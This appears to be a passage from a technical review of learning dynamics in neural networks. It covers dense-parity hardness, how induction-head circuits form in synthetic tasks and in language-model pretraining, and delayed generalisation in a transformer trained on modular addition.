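Starting weights of +1 and −1 do not make dense parity easy to learn in general. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) covers fully connected networks of any depth whose initial weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. In these networks, noisy gradient descent can efficiently do better than guessing only if the target correlates noticeably with a product of a few bits or of all but a few. A product of about half the bits satisfies neither condition. With d = 30 input bits, there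 are only 30 ways to leave out one bit but about 155 million ways to choose half of them.

The barrier therefore depends on the task, the initialisation and the noise together. Abbe and Boix-Adserà also caution that their theorems assume the input distribution doesn't change when the bits are rearranged or their signs flipped, an assumption real data rarely satisfies.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

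Some results about computational difficulty are no longer supported because they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n variables, in 2^o(n) time, which grows more slowly than any fixed exponential. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, with a computer-checked proof.

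The bounds on gradient descent in dense parity do not rely on this hypothesis. The gradient-variance and statistical-query bounds hold because different parities are uncorrelated, and the theorems about noisy gradient descent need no unproven assumption either. But these results limit only particular learning methods.

One related result does need an assumption. Abbe and Boix-Adserà showed that SGD on single examples cannot efficiently learn the sum of the bits modulo 8 from noisy labels if no polynomial-time algorithm can learn parities from noisy labels. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not contradict this assumption, because 2^o(n) time can be far longer than polynomial time. They also have no practical effect on training. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses,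 which is more than any computer could store.

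## Induction heads trained on synthetic sequences

Like dense parity, the induction circuit seems to offer no reward for a partial solution. Language models still form it within a narrow window of pretraining, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. Natural text contains too many patterns to show which one supplied the first signal, so several groups have trained small transformers on artificial sequences, where they control how much each part of the circuit can help on its own.

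### How the circuit works

Suppose a sequence contains A B and later ends with a second A, so that the right prediction is B. A transformer keeps a vector at each position, which at first describes only the token there and that token's place in the sequence. The circuit's two heads then work in three steps:

1. **Previous-token step.** At B, the previous-token head in the first layer adds a note to the vector that the token before was A.
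2. **Matching.** At the final A, the induction head in the second layer finds that the note at B matches the current token, and attends to B.
3. **Copying.** The same head reads the token at that position and raises the probability of B in the output.

A single layer cannot reliably complete the pattern A B … A with B, because the vector at B contains nothing about A before the first layer has run. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) compared networks with one and two layers on sequences of characters in which each trigger character was followed by the same character every time it appeared in a given sequence. From a trigger's second occurrence on, the two-layer network predicted the following character with 95% accuracy when the triggers varied between sequences, and with over 99% accuracy when they were fixed. The one-layer network reached only about 55%.

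### Random tokens with one repeated stretch

A typical sequence in Nanda's repeated-subsequence task is 7 2 8 3 1 9 3 8 3 1 9 9 2 5, in which the stretch 8 3 1 9 occurs twice. After the second 8, for example, the network should predict 3.

After a period of little progress, the network's loss dropped suddenly as it learned the task, even though a previous-token head alone does not lower the loss on such data. Copying alone can lower it.

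Within the repeated stretch, the correct next token has always appeared earlier in the sequence. A head that spreads its attention over all earlier tokens and copies their average to the output therefore raises the probability of the correct token, along with that of every other token that has appeared. If 10 of 1,000 possible tokens have appeared so far, a random guess among those 10 is right 1 time in 10, compared with 1 time in 1,000 for a guess among all possible tokens. Nanda did not test whether training started this way, but later experiments on similar tasks suggest that copying forms first.

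### Supplying parts throughout training

Singh and colleagues used the three-vector model to show that ready-made parts shorten a plateau, and they tested the same idea on transformers. Each of their sequences contains two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The network has to give that character's label. The labels change at random between sequences, so the network cannot memorise them and has to read them from the context. The standard version used 50 characters, five labels and networks with two attention layers of eight heads each.

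Accuracy first settled at about 50%. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so the network was already copying labels from the context, assigning roughly equal probability to the two in the sequence. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. Some of the early copying may have bypassed the second layer, because first-layer heads contributed directly to the output early in training but not by the end.

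Singh and colleagues used clamping to find out which parts were delayed by which others. An activation is a number the network computes while processing an input, such as the attention one position gives to another. Clamping holds chosen activations at their ideal final values from the first training step, while gradient descent trains everything else. The experiments on the induction circuit used only one of the eight second-layer heads, which kept the rest of the circuit simple.

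| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | What to write there, matching, copying | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching, copying | Sharper change, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The first layer, matching | Short plateau, then a change of about 50,000 iterations |
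| The first layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential, no plateau |

Singh and colleagues used these results to identify three interacting subcircuits. Subcircuit A is the first layer, which attends to the previous token and copies it forward. Subcircuit B matches the current token against the tokens that the first layer copied. Subcircuit C copies the label to the output. Label copying is easy once matching works, but it adds to the delay when it has to form together with the other two. Earlier work had concentrated on A and B and treated label copying as easy.

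A further experiment varied how well the clamped head did the matching. When the head put all its attention on the correct label, copying improved quickly from the start. With 70% on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one, copying still improved smoothly, but more slowly. When the head split its attention equally between the two, it didn't help, and the other heads learned the task with the usual plateau. As in the uv model, the quality of one part determines how fast the other forms.

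Adding more characters to the data slowed only the matching subcircuit, and adding more labels slowed only the copying subcircuit. Both changes delayed the whole circuit, so the full network's loss curve alone could not have shown which subcircuit was responsible.

Clamping the first layer to weights from a finished network is unreliable, because networks with different random starts store the notes in different directions of the vector. A second layer learned much faster from a first layer trained from the same starting weights than from one trained from different weights. Singh and colleagues therefore clamped ideal activations instead of weights. Their first-layer clamp also keeps the notes separate from the description of the current token, which makes the remaining task a little easier, so the fall from 200,000 to 75,000 iterations may slightly overstate how much of the delay comes from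 the first layer.

### What extra heads contribute

Singh and colleagues also trained networks in which only one second-layer head was active. Each of the eight heads learned the task alone, but later than the full network did. The delay varied between heads, although all eight runs began from the same weights.

This supports a modest version of the lottery-ticket explanation. Some heads start in a better position than others, and the circuit forms sooner when there are more heads, but it does not depend on one head having a rare, favorable start. The trained network was also highly redundant. It reached 98% accuracy using only its strongest head, and about 98% using only the other seven.

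### Starting with every weight at zero

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains where the first gradient comes from when no part of the circuit is supplied, which clamping does not show. It analyzes a small transformer whose weights all start at exactly zero, so the network has no chance overlap with the circuit. The uv model would never move from this starting point.

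The input is N item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and the network has to output that item's label. Three numbers describe the circuit: c is the strength of copying, m is the strength of matching, and p is the strength with which each label attends to the item just before it.

An attention layer with zero weights gives all earlier tokens the same score, and the softmax turns equal scores into equal attention. The second layer therefore returns the average of the 2N tokens in the context, and the correct label makes up 1/(2N) of that average. Passing a little of the average to the output brings the prediction closer to the correct label, so c has a gradient of 1/N from the first step.

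At that moment, the gradients on m and p are exactly zero, because better matching cannot change the output while c is zero and better notes from the first layer cannot change it while m is zero. But c soon grows, and m then receives a gradient even though the first layer is untrained. At the correct label, the untrained first layer has stored an average of the earlier tokens, and about 1/(2N) of that average is the item to be matched. This is a weak version of what a trained previous-token head would store there.

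Raising m by a small amount δ raises the correct label's attention score by about δ/(2N). The label starts with only about 1/(2N) of the attention, so its share rises by about δ/(4N²). The gradient on m is therefore of order 1/N², smaller than the first gradient on c by a factor of order N. Once m has grown, the gradient on p is proportional to m, because sharper notes now improve the match.

For large N, and while the second layer still attends almost evenly, the equations reduce to

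rate of change of c = (1 − c)/N

rate of change of m = c·eᵖ/(2N²)

rate of change of p = m × (rate of change of m).

The factor eᵖ comes from the softmax and measures how much more attention a label gives to its own item than to any other token. Solving the full equations for 100 pairs gives the following times, in units where the learning rate is 1.

| Time | State of the circuit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
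| 0 | c, m and p are all 0 | 1.000 |
| 69 | c reaches ½ | 0.996 |
| 9,700 | m reaches ½ | 0.995 |
| 17,200 | p reaches ½ | 0.995 |
| 24,500 | m is about 2.5 and p about 3 | 0.992 |
| 24,800 | The second layer attends mainly to the correct label | below 0.5 |

Muşat and colleagues proved that the order in the table holds whenever N is large enough. They count a part as having emerged when its strength reaches ½. Copying emerges first, after a time proportional to N. Matching emerges next and the previous-token step last, both after times proportional to N², so the whole circuit takes time on the order of N².

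The circuit meets this definition of emergence well before it is useful. When p reaches ½ in the example, the correct label receives 0.504% of the attention, up from 0.5% at the start. The theorem therefore gives the time at which the parts have begun to form, but not when the loss falls.

The simplified equations can fill this gap. Once c is close to 1, the third equation gives p = m²/2. Putting this into the second shows that the time needed to reach a given m is

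2N² × the area under e^(−x²/2) from x = 0 to x = m.

This is half of a bell curve, with a total area of about 1.25 however large m becomes. The drop in the loss therefore comes at about 2.5N², or 25,000 for 100 pairs, close to the full solution. This estimate is ours, not part of the published theorem, but it suggests that the visible drop follows the same N² law.

The growth of m and p is also a clear case of joint formation, because a larger p speeds up m through the factor eᵖ and a larger m speeds up p. Both are still small after two thirds of the wait, then rise steeply together. The loss stays above 0.99 for about 99% of the time before the drop, although at least one part has a useful gradient throughout.

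Matching and the previous-token step therefore did have zero signal, as in the naive puzzle, but only at the first instant. Copying had a weak signal from the way attention averages its inputs. That signal created one for matching, which created one for the previous-token step. Nanda's comparison with the evolution of the eye fits, except that copying, not the previous-token head, is the part that is useful first.

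### What the theorem assumes

The N² theorem describes a simplified network and an idealised form of training:

- Training follows the exact population gradient in infinitely small steps.
- Only c, m and p can change.
- All items, labels and position vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.
- The final item always comes from the last pair.
- No position can attend to itself.
- Each layer stores its output next to its input instead of adding the two together, and the loss is the squared error.

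Muşat and colleagues give a reason for restricting training to a few numbers. With D-dimensional items and labels, the simplified network has 28D² weights, or 28,672 for D = 32. They proved that if training starts at zero and the data have no preferred direction, the weights can move along only 19 directions, whatever the size of the network. In experiments, the weights grew large along only three of these directions, which correspond to c, m and p.

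Because the inputs are assumed to be perpendicular, every example has the same loss for given values of c, m and p. Every example also has the same gradient for these three numbers, so there is no batch noise to hide a signal of order 1/N². Such noise caused most of the difficulty in hidden-direction tasks and parity. The theorem therefore does not establish how many examples a circuit with very many pairs would need.

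Placing the relevant pair last simplifies the matching signal, because the correct label is then the only earlier position whose average contains the item. If the pair came earlier, the first layer would average over fewer tokens at its label, so the item would make up a larger share of that average. But the averages at later positions would also contain the item, in more diluted form, so more positions would compete with the correct label.

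### Checks against ordinary training

Muşat and colleagues also trained a standard transformer with two attention layers of one head each. They initialized its weights randomly and trained it on sequences of eight pairs, using AdamW and a cross-entropy loss. After 300 steps of 512 sequences, the same three patterns dominated its weights. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second layer matched the current token against what the first had retrieved, and the output layer copied the token the second layer had found.

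They then trained all the weights of the simplified network on random batches, with the relevant pair in any position. The loss fell as c, m and p grew. When they trained only these three parameters, the loss curves were very similar and the circuit formed slightly sooner, so its formation had not depended on any other part of the network. However, they checked the N² law only in the three-parameter network, under the conditions of the theorem.

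In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained standard transformers on a similar recall task with the Adam optimiser. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs multiplied that time by about 4.8, compared with 4 under an N² law. The two attention layers learned their patterns together in a single transition.

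The similar exponents are encouraging but do not confirm the theory in detail. Adam rescales weak gradients, and Zucchet and colleagues found that the exponents on a related task varied with the optimiser and architecture. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent slowed learning considerably and made it more sensitive to task difficulty.

A simpler model in the same paper helps explain why the exponent is near 2. It has output weights and one attention layer, which must learn to select a single token out of T. Uniform attention again gives the output weights the first learning signal, and attention starts to sharpen only after these weights have grown. The plateau's length is roughly proportional to T. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that an induction circuit takes longer because it must learn two selective attention patterns together, each of which contributes to the exponent.

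The same model predicts that repeating the relevant token B times shortens the plateau by a factor of about B, because the token then makes up more of the average. In the recall task, repeating the relevant item in the context made the circuit form up to four times sooner, but too much repetition led the network to choose the most frequent answer instead of learning the general rule.

### Holding parts back

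An earlier experiment by Bietti and colleagues also shows this order of learning. They froze chosen weights at their random starting values for the first 300 steps. When they froze the output weights, the attention weights learned nothing. When they trained only the output weights, those weights learned the right associations while attention was still spread nearly evenly, although the network's predictions remained poor. After that, matching was easier to learn before the previous-token step than after it, and learning the two together worked better still.

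Bietti and colleagues explain the first signal much as Muşat and colleagues do. When a trigger occurs again, the character that should follow it is always in the context, while other characters are no more common there than in other sequences. Averaged over many sequences, this small excess identifies the character to copy. They also prove, for a simplified version of the task, that three gradient steps can build the circuit if the first changes only the output weights, the second only the matching weights and the third only the previous-token weights.

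Experiments of this kind can impose an order through the choice of which weights to train. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) warns that freezing blocks of weights can hide how several heads learn together. The order is more convincing because it also follows from equations in which c, m and p can all change from the start.

### When the average is uninformative

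If attention spread evenly over the words supplies the first learning signal, a task should be much harder to learn when the average of the words carries no information about the answer. Snell, Zhong and colleagues tested this before the work on induction heads, in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021). They trained translation-style recurrent networks with one attention head to copy a list of 40 words. When they drew the words from a vocabulary of 60, the network learned the task in all 20 runs. In the other version, every list contained the same 40 words in a different order, so the average was identical for every list. Some of those runs failed, and the rest learned more slowly.

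Chance mattered much more without the structural signal. Snell and colleagues sorted random starting weights for the attention head into good ones, which led to success, and bad ones, which did not, then built networks with eight heads. Networks with eight bad heads usually failed, while those with seven bad heads and one good one usually succeeded. One head is enough to perform the task, so the extra heads helped by providing more chances of a good start. This result resembles the original lottery-ticket explanation, but the task was designed to remove the more reliable source of a first gradient.

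An informative average does not guarantee success either. In another task, the network had to rearrange 40 words according to a fixed but arbitrary permutation. The words again came from a vocabulary of 60, so the average was as informative as in the copying task, which the network always learned. Yet the network failed to learn the permutation task every time. Snell and colleagues attribute the failure to the recurrent network's tendency to attend to words in order, which made the required attention pattern hard to learn even after the network knew which word to output.

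## Induction heads in language-model pretraining

In natural text, it is harder to tell whether a missing partner holds the induction circuit back.

### An abrupt change early in training

The best-known evidence comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They followed 34 transformers, with up to 13 billion parameters, through training on web text, books and code. To measure how much a model gains from context, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, the gain was below 0.15 nats at first, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and hardly changed after that. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

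Induction heads appeared in the same window. Olsson and colleagues detected them with a prefix-matching score, for which they gave the model a random sequence twice and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. One-layer models never developed induction heads and gained little from context.

The timing is much better established for small models. Olsson and colleagues saved a checkpoint of these models every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, and saw the change at 1 to 3 billion tokens. For each large model they had only about 15 checkpoints, and the amount of training doubled from each checkpoint to the next. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is the gap between two consecutive checkpoints.

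### Supplying the previous token

Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that the induction head no longer needed a previous-token head. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. In the altered model, each key is a mixture of two neighbouring keys:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1).

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. When s is small, a head that searches for A finds its match at the token after A, which is the one to copy, so one layer is enough for the whole circuit.

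With this alteration, one-layer models went through the abrupt change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models trained the same way. Olsson and colleagues trained the altered version only at these two depths.

This is good evidence that a missing partner caused part of the delay. If the model had spent all that time learning to match and copy, supplying previous-token information from the start would not have made the change happen earlier. The uv model gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If s starts at ½, half of each key describes the previous token from the first step, compared with a hundredth when an untrained first-layer head spreads its attention over 100 tokens. The initial gradient on matching would therefore be about 50 times stronger.

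The change was still abrupt in the altered one-layer models, probably because matching and copying still had to form together. Singh and colleagues saw the same pattern on synthetic data when they clamped the first layer.

However, the alteration means that the model no longer has to attend to the previous token, store its identity, or learn in the second layer where to find that information. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the abrupt change might happen when layers learn to pass information to each other in general, and the altered keys bypass that step too. The experiment therefore shows that the missing first-layer information delayed the circuit, but not that the previous-token head lacked a gradient of its own.

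### Parts that pay on their own

In natural text, a previous-token head can be useful without an induction head. For example, "as" is likely to follow "well" if the word before "well" was "as", but not if it was "oil". A model that uses only the current word can't distinguish these cases, but a model with a previous-token head that feeds directly into the prediction can, and such sequences are common in text. Nanda's third explanation is that the previous-token head first forms for this reason, so it is already in place when the induction head forms. On this account, the lack of an induction head never hindered the previous-token head from forming.

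Copying can also reduce the loss by itself, because words that have appeared once in a text tend to appear again. Olsson and colleagues note that one-layer models contain simple copying heads, although these models gain little from long contexts. Matching may therefore be the only part that cannot form until the others have.

Early gains do not always speed up learning. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) describes transformers trained on sequences from random Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before. The transformers first predicted tokens from how often each had occurred in the context, then switched abruptly to using pairs of tokens. The paper reports evidence that the simpler solution delayed the better one.

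Some indirect evidence suggests that the previous-token head does not need a payoff of its own. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, generated artificial text by choosing each token according to how often it follows the current one in real web text. Once the current token is known, the one before it adds little to the prediction unless a pair repeats. They then varied two properties of the repeats:

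- frequency, the share of positions at which a token A recurs after an earlier A B
- reliability, the probability that B follows again.

In Aoyama and colleagues' experiment with 60 two-layer models, induction heads formed when the repeats were frequent and reliable enough. According to the formula they fitted, a prefix-matching score of 0.5 requires a reliability of about 0.37 when the frequency is 10%, and 0.89 when it is 1%. They did not design the experiment to test whether previous-token heads help on their own, but the results suggest that the circuit can form even when these heads barely help by themselves.

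Aoyama and colleagues also tried data in which each token was independent of the one before, apart from the imposed repeats. No induction heads formed according to the prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures showed partial induction-like behaviour in some of these models. They suspect that a model may not learn to use earlier tokens when the current one has no bearing on the next. Nanda's small network did learn to continue repeats among independent tokens, so this failure does not occur in every setup.

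### Which part appears first

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, provide some evidence on the order in which these heads form. They retrained four public language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 14 to 160 million parameters. For each model, they chose one window of training steps that covered the growth of a previous-token head and another that covered the growth of an induction head. The previous-token window ended 100 steps before the induction window in three of the models and 800 steps before it in the smallest. Each step processes about 2 million tokens.

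This suggests that previous-token heads mature slightly earlier. But Chen and colleagues chose the windows to analyse training data, not to compare starting times, and they scored the two kinds of head with different measures.

Even knowing the exact order in which the two parts formed would not show which caused the other to form. In the simplified equations of Muşat and colleagues, matching reaches a strength of ½ before the previous-token step does, but the previous-token step reaches 3 first. A researcher who looked only for strong heads would see the previous-token head first, although its entire gradient had come through matching.

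Checkpoint studies record when each part becomes large enough to measure, but the gradients that started its growth may have acted much earlier. Two parts can also appear together because both depend on something that nobody measured. Finding the cause requires changing the training run or separating the gradient into its sources.

### Three sources of gradient

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, developed a way to separate the gradient. They asked why transformers compute features that do not help to predict the immediate next token. The note "after A" at token B is such a feature if it matters only when A appears again. For a representation at a given position and layer, they divide the training gradient into three components that add up to the whole:

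- The direct component comes from the prediction of the next token at that position. The note receives it if knowing that A came before B helps to predict what follows B.
- The pre-cached component comes from predictions at later positions, which use attention to read the representation. This is how an induction head can strengthen the gradient on its previous-token head.
- The shared component comes from computations that do not pass through the representation at all. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned where it is useful also appears where it is not.

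In these terms, a previous-token head that is useful on its own gets a direct gradient, while one that depends on its partner needs a pre-cached gradient. Rofin and colleagues did not measure these components for induction heads in a language model, but they tested a similar circuit on a toy task. Each sequence began with ten random tokens, followed by ten drawn from whichever tokens had most often followed A. The natural solution is for the first layer to mark the tokens that come after A and the second to attend to them. When Rofin and colleagues blocked the pre-cached gradient, two-layer transformers could not learn the task. The marks did not help predict the random tokens, so the first layer had to learn from later predictions.

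They measured the share of each source in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Only some squares affect which moves are legal next. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, in arbitrary units, for how far each component moved the model's representation of a square towards its final form, summed over training.

| Source of gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
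|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-cached | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Shared | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |
| All three | 12.1 to 19.1 | 4.4 to 10.1 |

For squares with no immediate use, the direct component was indistinguishable from zero. The pre-cached component was positive but small, and most of the gradient was probably shared. These figures come from one training run and cover only the 16 central squares.

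If language models behave similarly, a previous-token head could get most of its early gradient from common phrases. A head that learns to record the previous token because this helps predict phrases like "as well as" would also record it in the middle of a rare surname, where the information isn't useful until the name appears again.

Later predictions do matter in language, however. On short children's stories, blocking the pre-cached gradient raised a small transformer's loss from 2.53 to 3.29. The model learned parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well either way. Rofin and colleagues did not test for previous-token notes in this experiment, so the increase in loss does not show how much the induction circuit depends on pre-caching.

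### What the timing suggests about the signal

Aoyama and colleagues also found that two training settings predict when induction heads begin to form in natural text. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters with various batch and context sizes, and added public models of up to 7 billion. With B sequences per batch and C tokens per sequence, the fitted law is

number of updates = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

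For sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates with 16 sequences per batch and about 780 with 512. The larger batch needs fewer updates but more data, about 410 million tokens instead of 46 million.

The law's exponent for batch size implies that doubling the batch reduces the number of updates before the circuit forms by about 23%. The reduction would be zero if noise had no effect and 50% if noise were the only limit, which suggests that noise causes only part of the delay. Doubling the context reduces the number of updates by about 35%, perhaps because longer texts contain more repeated pairs as well as more tokens.

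The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at 0.986. This somewhat overstates the law's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, which are also in the prediction. The law also seems to depend on other training settings. For the small models of Olsson and colleagues, it predicts a start at about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the change they saw at 1 to 3 billion. They used longer contexts than any used to fit the law, and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens.

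Model size had no significant effect. This counts against a strong version of the lottery-ticket explanation, in which larger models should start sooner because they have more heads that might begin in a lucky position. A structural signal, such as evenly spread attention, does not depend on the number of heads. The evidence is not conclusive, because random overlaps also shrink as models get wider, which could cancel the benefit of having more heads.

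Aoyama and colleagues then varied the share of training texts that contained a repeated pair. With fewer repeats, induction heads grew more slowly once they had started to form, and at a share of 30% none formed within a billion tokens. But the starting point did not shift significantly, as it should have if repeated pairs supplied the whole early signal. The start may also depend on parts that the model learns for other purposes, though with so few settings a moderate delay could have gone undetected.

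### Which training data build the circuit

Chen and colleagues estimated how much each training sequence in a window strengthened a chosen induction head, then retrained the models without the most influential sequences (about 10% of the data or less) or with extra copies of them. Removing these sequences delayed the head's formation and repeating them sped it up, while the same changes to random sequences had little effect. Many of the most influential sequences were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, or a few repeated characters. The heads eventually reached similar strength in all versions, so removing the influential sequences only slowed their formation.

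The influential sequences were spread evenly over the window, with no cluster just before the head's sudden rise. Sequences from earlier or later in training worked about as well when Chen and colleagues moved them into the middle of the rise. This pattern would come from a steady signal that amplifies itself, not from a lucky batch that set off the change.

Chen and colleagues also masked the gradients of a random 95% of the sequences during a window partway through the head's growth, and the head still improved. The masking left about 51 of the 1,024 sequences in each batch and made the gradient about 4.5 times noisier, so by then the signal must have been well above the noise. But the partners were already partly formed, so the experiment does not show how strong the signal was at the start, when it would have been weakest.

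Masking a smaller, carefully chosen part of the data has a much larger effect. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model and left out the loss on every token that completed a repeated pair, 31.7% of all tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% after normal training. When they masked the same number of tokens at random, accuracy was 93.5%. The signal for induction therefore comes overwhelmingly from repeated pairs, even if other text helps to build the parts.

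This intervention removes the useful signal and also adds an opposing one. Suppose A B appeared earlier and A appears again. If B follows, the new method ignores the prediction, so the loss counts only the cases in which something else follows. An induction head that predicts B is wrong in all of these cases, so the gradient pushes against it. Şahin and colleagues found that their model became worse at repeating natural text as training went on, as one would expect from an opposing signal. The control with random masking does not separate the effect of the opposing signal from the effect of losing the useful one.

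## Modular addition: replacing one working solution with another

An opposing signal seems most likely when a network already has a working solution. If a better solution needs several new parts, the first one to form doesn't help by itself, and weakening the old solution to make room raises the loss. The best-studied case is a small transformer that learns modular addition first by memorising the answers and then by calculating them.

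### Memorising first, generalising later

The task is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 wraps around to 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,800 pairs, and tested it on the rest. They used strong weight decay and included all the training pairs in every training step.

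The network had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 steps, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around step 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. This kind of delayed generalisation is called grokking.

Training favours memorising here only because the gradient averages over the training pairs rather than all pairs. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% of the pairs or more, the network generalised at once. With 10% or 20%, it did not generalise within 40,000 steps.

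In his 2022 post, Nanda reported the same pattern in other tasks. A transformer learning to add five-digit numbers showed a sudden drop in loss when it had unlimited examples, and grokking when it had 700 examples and weight decay. He speculated that memorising happens first because, unlike the general solution, it does not need several parts to form together.

### The parts of the general solution

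Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It uses waves of a few frequencies. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The calculation then has three steps:

1. **Embedding.** The network converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. This places the 113 numbers around a circle.
2. **Multiplication.** The attention and later layers multiply these values to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar expression for the sine. Adding 113 to a + b turns the circle a whole number of times, so the wrap-around takes care of itself.
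3. **Readout.** For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

Each step needs the other two. Without the waves, the network has nothing suitable to multiply. Without the multiplication, the output is the sum of a function of *a* and a function of *b*. Over all pairs, no such sum beats guessing, because either number alone leaves all 113 answers equally likely. The readout has to use the same frequency as the embedding, or it can't turn the product into the right answer.

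The frequencies depend on each other much less. A single frequency already favours the correct answer, but only just, with a score of 1 against 0.998 for the best wrong answer. The main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain where the first signal comes from in a simpler network with one hidden layer. They trained it mainly on all pairs modulo 23. Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and the frequencies compete within each neuron. The winning frequency starts out strong and has input and output waves that are closest to being in step. In their network of 512 neurons, each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. A neuron's starting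 weights therefore determined which frequency it learned, but a wide network did not depend on any particular neuron having favorable starting weights.

The growth resembles that of a product of three numbers. If the hidden neurons square their input, a frequency's contribution is proportional to

α²β cos(δ),

where α and β are the strengths of the input and output waves and δ is how far they are out of step. When δ exceeds a quarter turn, the cosine is negative and both strengths shrink at first. But the gradient also turns the waves towards each other, so the opposing signal removes itself, much as it does when a product starts with the wrong sign.

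### Growth behind a flat test loss

Knowing the final circuit, Nanda and colleagues could look for it earlier in training. They used two progress measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when they keep only the five key frequencies in the network's outputs. It falls as the general circuit improves.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when they remove those frequencies and keep everything else. It rises as the network's answers come to depend on the general circuit.

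| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

At the end of memorisation, the network was not using the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 steps, it came to rely on them even for pairs it had already memorised. The test loss stayed high because what remained of the memorised solution still interfered with the outputs for new pairs. The test loss dropped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed these remnants.

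This steady progress is strong evidence against a random walk. If the weights had wandered among equally good solutions until they found the general one by chance, neither measure should have moved steadily for thousands of steps beforehand. Training also had no batch noise to drive such a walk. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports grokking on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent on the full training set and no momentum, so the gradient can complete the switch without noise.

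*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures used here have the same limitation. They show that the circuit was growing, but Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the switch would come.

### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

A reader of Nanda's 2022 post asked why training would strengthen a general circuit that barely exists. Larger weights increase the penalty, and weakening the memorised solution too soon raises the loss. Nanda suspected that training strengthens the general circuit and weakens the memorised solution at the same time, but he had not investigated this in detail.

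A small extension of the uv model shows how this can happen. It is our own illustration and assumes plain gradient descent. Let the general circuit add uv to the correct answer's score on every training pair, and let the memorised solution add the rest. Let s be the amount by which the loss would fall per unit of extra score. With weight decay of strength λ,

rate of change of u = s·v − λu.

As the network memorises, the loss approaches zero and s shrinks. It does not reach zero, though, because weight decay keeps eroding the memorised solution, which settles where the push from the loss balances the erosion. Suppose memorising takes C times as much squared weight as the general circuit for the same score. The balance is then at s = Cλ, and if u and v are equal,

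rate of change of u = (C − 1)λu.

If C is above 1, the general circuit grows from any starting size, and the memorised solution shrinks to match. With λ = 0.001 and C = 3, growing from 0.01 to 1 takes about 2,300 units of time, compared with 4.6 if there is no memorised solution and no decay. Memorising makes the signal hundreds of times weaker in this example but doesn't reverse it. If C is below 1, the signal opposes the circuit. Without weight decay, s keeps falling towards zero and growth keeps slowing.

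A circuit that needs three parts is less certain to form. Its parts grow at the rate λu(Cu − 1), so they grow only if they are already larger than 1/C when memorising is complete. The addition circuit's parts may have exceeded this threshold because they did not start out tiny. In a random embedding of 113 numbers, the component at each of the 56 frequencies has about 13% of the embedding's length.

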